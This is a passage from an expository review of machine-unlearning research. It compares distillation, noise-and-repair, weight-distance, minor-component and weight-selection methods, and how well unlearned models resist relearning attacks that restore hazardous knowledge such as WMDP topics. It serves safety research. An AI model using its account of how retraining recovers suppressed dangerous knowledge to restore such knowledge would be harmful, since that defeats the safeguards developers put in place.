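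There is little evidence from people. In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) taught 31 students to expect a blast of air on the neck after seeing a virtual spider. The next day, after two more blasts, students who had been through gradual extinction startled less at the spider than the others did, but they did not sweat less or rate the danger lower. The test took place in a new virtual room, so it combined reinstatement with renewal. *The effect of gradual extinction training* examined renewal and rapid relearning but was inconclusive on both, because people in the gradual group still expected the unpleasant outcome when extinction ended.

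### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

More drastically, developers can replace the weights altogether. They can use distillation to train a new student network on the outputs of a teacher network that has undergone unlearning. The student may copy the teacher's behaviour without acquiring the knowledge that unlearning suppressed.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the student's starting weights matter. They trained language models with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the material to forget. The teacher was a reference model trained only on English. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained all three on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster, while the other student was about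 as slow as the teacher. Because the two students had been giving almost the same answers, the difference came from their weights. The result was the same for models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Developers who need unlearning rarely have a reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had been through GradDiff, RMU or a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Students that started from random weights relearned the forgotten material far more slowly than these teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor, as with RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of the retained problems and still solved 6.8% of the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method's teacher.

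The drawback is that the student has to learn everything else again. The researchers' other procedure, which adds noise to an unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation, reduces this cost. Each weight starts at

(1 − α)·w + α·β·z,

where w is its value in the unlearned model and z is a random number of the kind used to initialise a network. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.21. A larger α made the model slower to relearn but also slower to repair. Even the strongest setting took only 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining on filtered data, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training text.

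The amount of random noise, β, mattered little compared with α. Even setting β to zero, which only shrinks every weight, could work. Shrinking the weights is the kind of damage that made partial relearning harmful in Stone and Jupp's linear network, but here a long repair follows.

The method did less well on a realistic problem. It slowed relearning of the hazardous topics in WMDP by a Gemma model with two billion weights, but lowered the model's score on general knowledge by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

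### Moving away from the original weights

If a student with new weights resists relearning, its distance from the old weights might be the reason. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They made the classifiers unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Unusual pictures are a better test because a classifier usually recognises typical ones even without training on them.

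After unlearning, several methods left accuracy on these pictures at around 50%, close to that of the retrained reference model. The researchers then trained the classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's stayed at about 50%. The retain set contained none of the forgotten pictures, so this is a form of spontaneous recovery. The recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with similar images that the classifiers had never seen.

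The methods differed in how far they had moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this as

distance = √(Σ (w_i − v_i)²),

where v_i is the original value of weight i and w_i is its value after unlearning. Models that had moved further generally recovered less. The researchers then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights directly. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods did.

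A third method tries to put an obstacle between the old weights and the new ones by making a model halfway between them perform badly. It created the obstacle but moved the weights less and gave less protection, which supports the idea that distance itself mattered in these classifiers.

The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images. The study has the advantage of a clear reference model, but its evidence is about particular pictures in small classifiers, not facts in a language model.

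### Aiming at minor components

A third approach is to look for changes that retraining is slow to reverse. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the hidden states of a Llama model with eight billion weights. They found the direction along which the states for the forget set varied most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. The first few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and the many minor components after them each accounted for little.

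Unlearning changed mainly the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor ones. In a simplified mathematical model, the share that retraining reverses along component k is about

1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variation along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·T is 1, a component with a variation of 4 recovers by 98%, and one with a variation of 0.04 by only 4%. This agrees with the idea of a shared override, since many texts have the dominant components in common.

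The proposed method subtracts the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts more on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. One set of facts was the dates of twentieth-century events. The gradient filter in the table is Sondej and Yang's method, which removes shared features from each update.

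| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Dates after unlearning | Dates after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 68.4% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with minor components | 52.0% | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| RMU with gradient filter | 57.1% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 57.2% | 31.7% | 33.7% |

The gradient filter provided most of the protection. Targeting minor components alone reduced the recovery from 31 points to 24 and lowered general knowledge by another five points. Combining it with the filter reduced the recovery from seven points to two without lowering general knowledge further. With a different base method and both additions, general knowledge fell only to 63.8%, and accuracy on the dates was 30.9% after retraining.

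A control on one of the other sets supports the proposed mechanism. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant directions and 37.6% when they removed an equal number of random ones.

But the researchers' own formula implies that minor components do recover, only slowly. With a hundred times as many retraining steps, the component with a variation of 0.04 would also recover by 98%. The researchers also argue that corrections along minor components tend to cancel out across many texts, so even unlimited retraining could not rebuild them reliably. That argument comes from a simplified model, and the experiments used limited retraining.

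### Which weights move matters more than how far

In *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues challenge distance from a model's original weights as a measure of lasting removal. They added random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which moved it about as far from its original weights as a model they had unlearned by setting selected weights to zero. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of the questions on the unwanted topic correctly, compared with 58.3% before, so the noise had removed almost nothing that retraining could bring back.

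The researchers propose a score that depends on which weights have changed. For each weight, they compare how active its input is on the forget set and on the retain set. Let x_f and x_r be these two activities. The weight's importance for the forget set is F = |w|·x_f/x_r, and its importance for the retain set is R = |w|·x_r/x_f. If D lists the squared changes to all the weights, the score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

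where cos is 1 for two lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists at right angles.

Suppose a network has two weights of size 2. The first has twice as much activity on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second has half as much. Then F is (4, 1) and R is (1, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a score of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Changing both weights equally gives a score of zero, however large the change.

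This should matter because, when a network trains on a text, the change in each weight is proportional to the activity of its input. Training on the retain set therefore barely changes weights whose inputs are active only for the forgotten material, so an edit to those weights survives. This protection weakens if the retraining data includes the forgotten material.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 unlearned language models on TOFU, leaving out any that had collapsed. If greater distance protected a model from recovery, the rank correlation between distance and recovery would be near −1. The correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the new score. When they excluded models unlearned by the team's own pruning method, which the score might favour, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. The score is better at separating selective changes from diffuse ones than at ranking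 diffuse methods such as NPO and RMU.

The language-model study shows that developers cannot infer durability from distance alone. It does not refute the work on image classifiers, because the models that Siddiqui and colleagues pushed furthest away also had to relearn the retain set, and the language-model study did not include them.

The pruning method zeroes the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. In one test, it lowered the model's overall usefulness score from the reference model's 0.593 to about 0.41. Chen and colleagues then retrained this model and others on the forget and retain sets together. They scored how much of an answer a model could complete by itself, so a model that needed the first three words of a ten-word answer would score about 0.7.

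| Passes through the data | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Every unlearned model gave most of the answers after ten passes. The reference model also reached 0.365, so part of each recovery was new learning. The pruned model offers the fairest comparison, because it started almost level with the reference model and still finished far ahead. Some of the pruned model's gain may reflect general repair, since its usefulness also improved.

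The table covers only three methods and leaves out distillation, weight distance and minor components, so it is not evidence that those fail after long retraining. A student with entirely new weights might stay close to the reference after long retraining, as it did in the shorter tests by Lee and colleagues.

### Has anyone tried gradual unlearning?

None of these methods closely resembles reconsolidation. In Nader's rats, the reminder made one memory changeable without affecting others, and that memory later became stable again. A network's weights are never stable in this sense, because developers can change any of them at any time, with or without retrieving a fact. The nearest similarity is that training mostly changes weights whose inputs are active, so training on a text that calls on a fact can also alter that fact. But this is true of all training, and retrieving a fact does not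 open a brief period afterwards in which it can be changed.

Partly randomising a model and then repairing it is only superficially like reconsolidation, in which a memory becomes unstable and then settles. The randomising damages everything the model has learned, and what the model keeps depends on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on during the repair. Full distillation is even less like reconsolidation, because it trains a new network on the old network's answers and leaves the old network unchanged.

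*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) comes closest to unlearning in steps, by repeatedly mixing the current weights with random ones. If each step replaced 10% of every weight, about 35% of the original value would remain after ten steps and 1% after 44. With enough steps, the weights become indistinguishable from those of an untrained network. This method gradually changes the weights themselves, whereas gradual extinction gradually changes the learner's evidence.

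A closer counterpart would lower the target probability of each true answer in stages, starting near the model's current prediction. No one seems to have published a direct test of this. In a linear network, lowering the targets in stages would produce the same final weights as lowering them all at once, because every update is a combination of the same inputs. In the earlier example of ten facts with a shared form, each fact would keep 10/11 of its weight with either method. The benefit in rats depends on an inference about causes, which is not part of a linear network's learning rule.

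Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned language model infers which task a prompt calls for. If so, sudden training on refusals or wrong answers could teach the model to recognise an unlearning task without changing its older knowledge. Training on familiar text with small changes might instead lead it to revise that knowledge.

Developers could test this with three copies of a model trained on facts about invented authors. One copy would receive targets that fall in stages, another would receive the same targets in scrambled order, and the third would receive the final targets from the start. All three would get the same number of updates and stop at the same accuracy. The developers would then retrain each copy on some of the facts and test it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. If the gradual copy recovered least, the order of the targets would have mattered, as the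 order of the shocks did for the rats. If all three recovered equally, the model would be acting like the linear network, and gradual unlearning would offer no protection.
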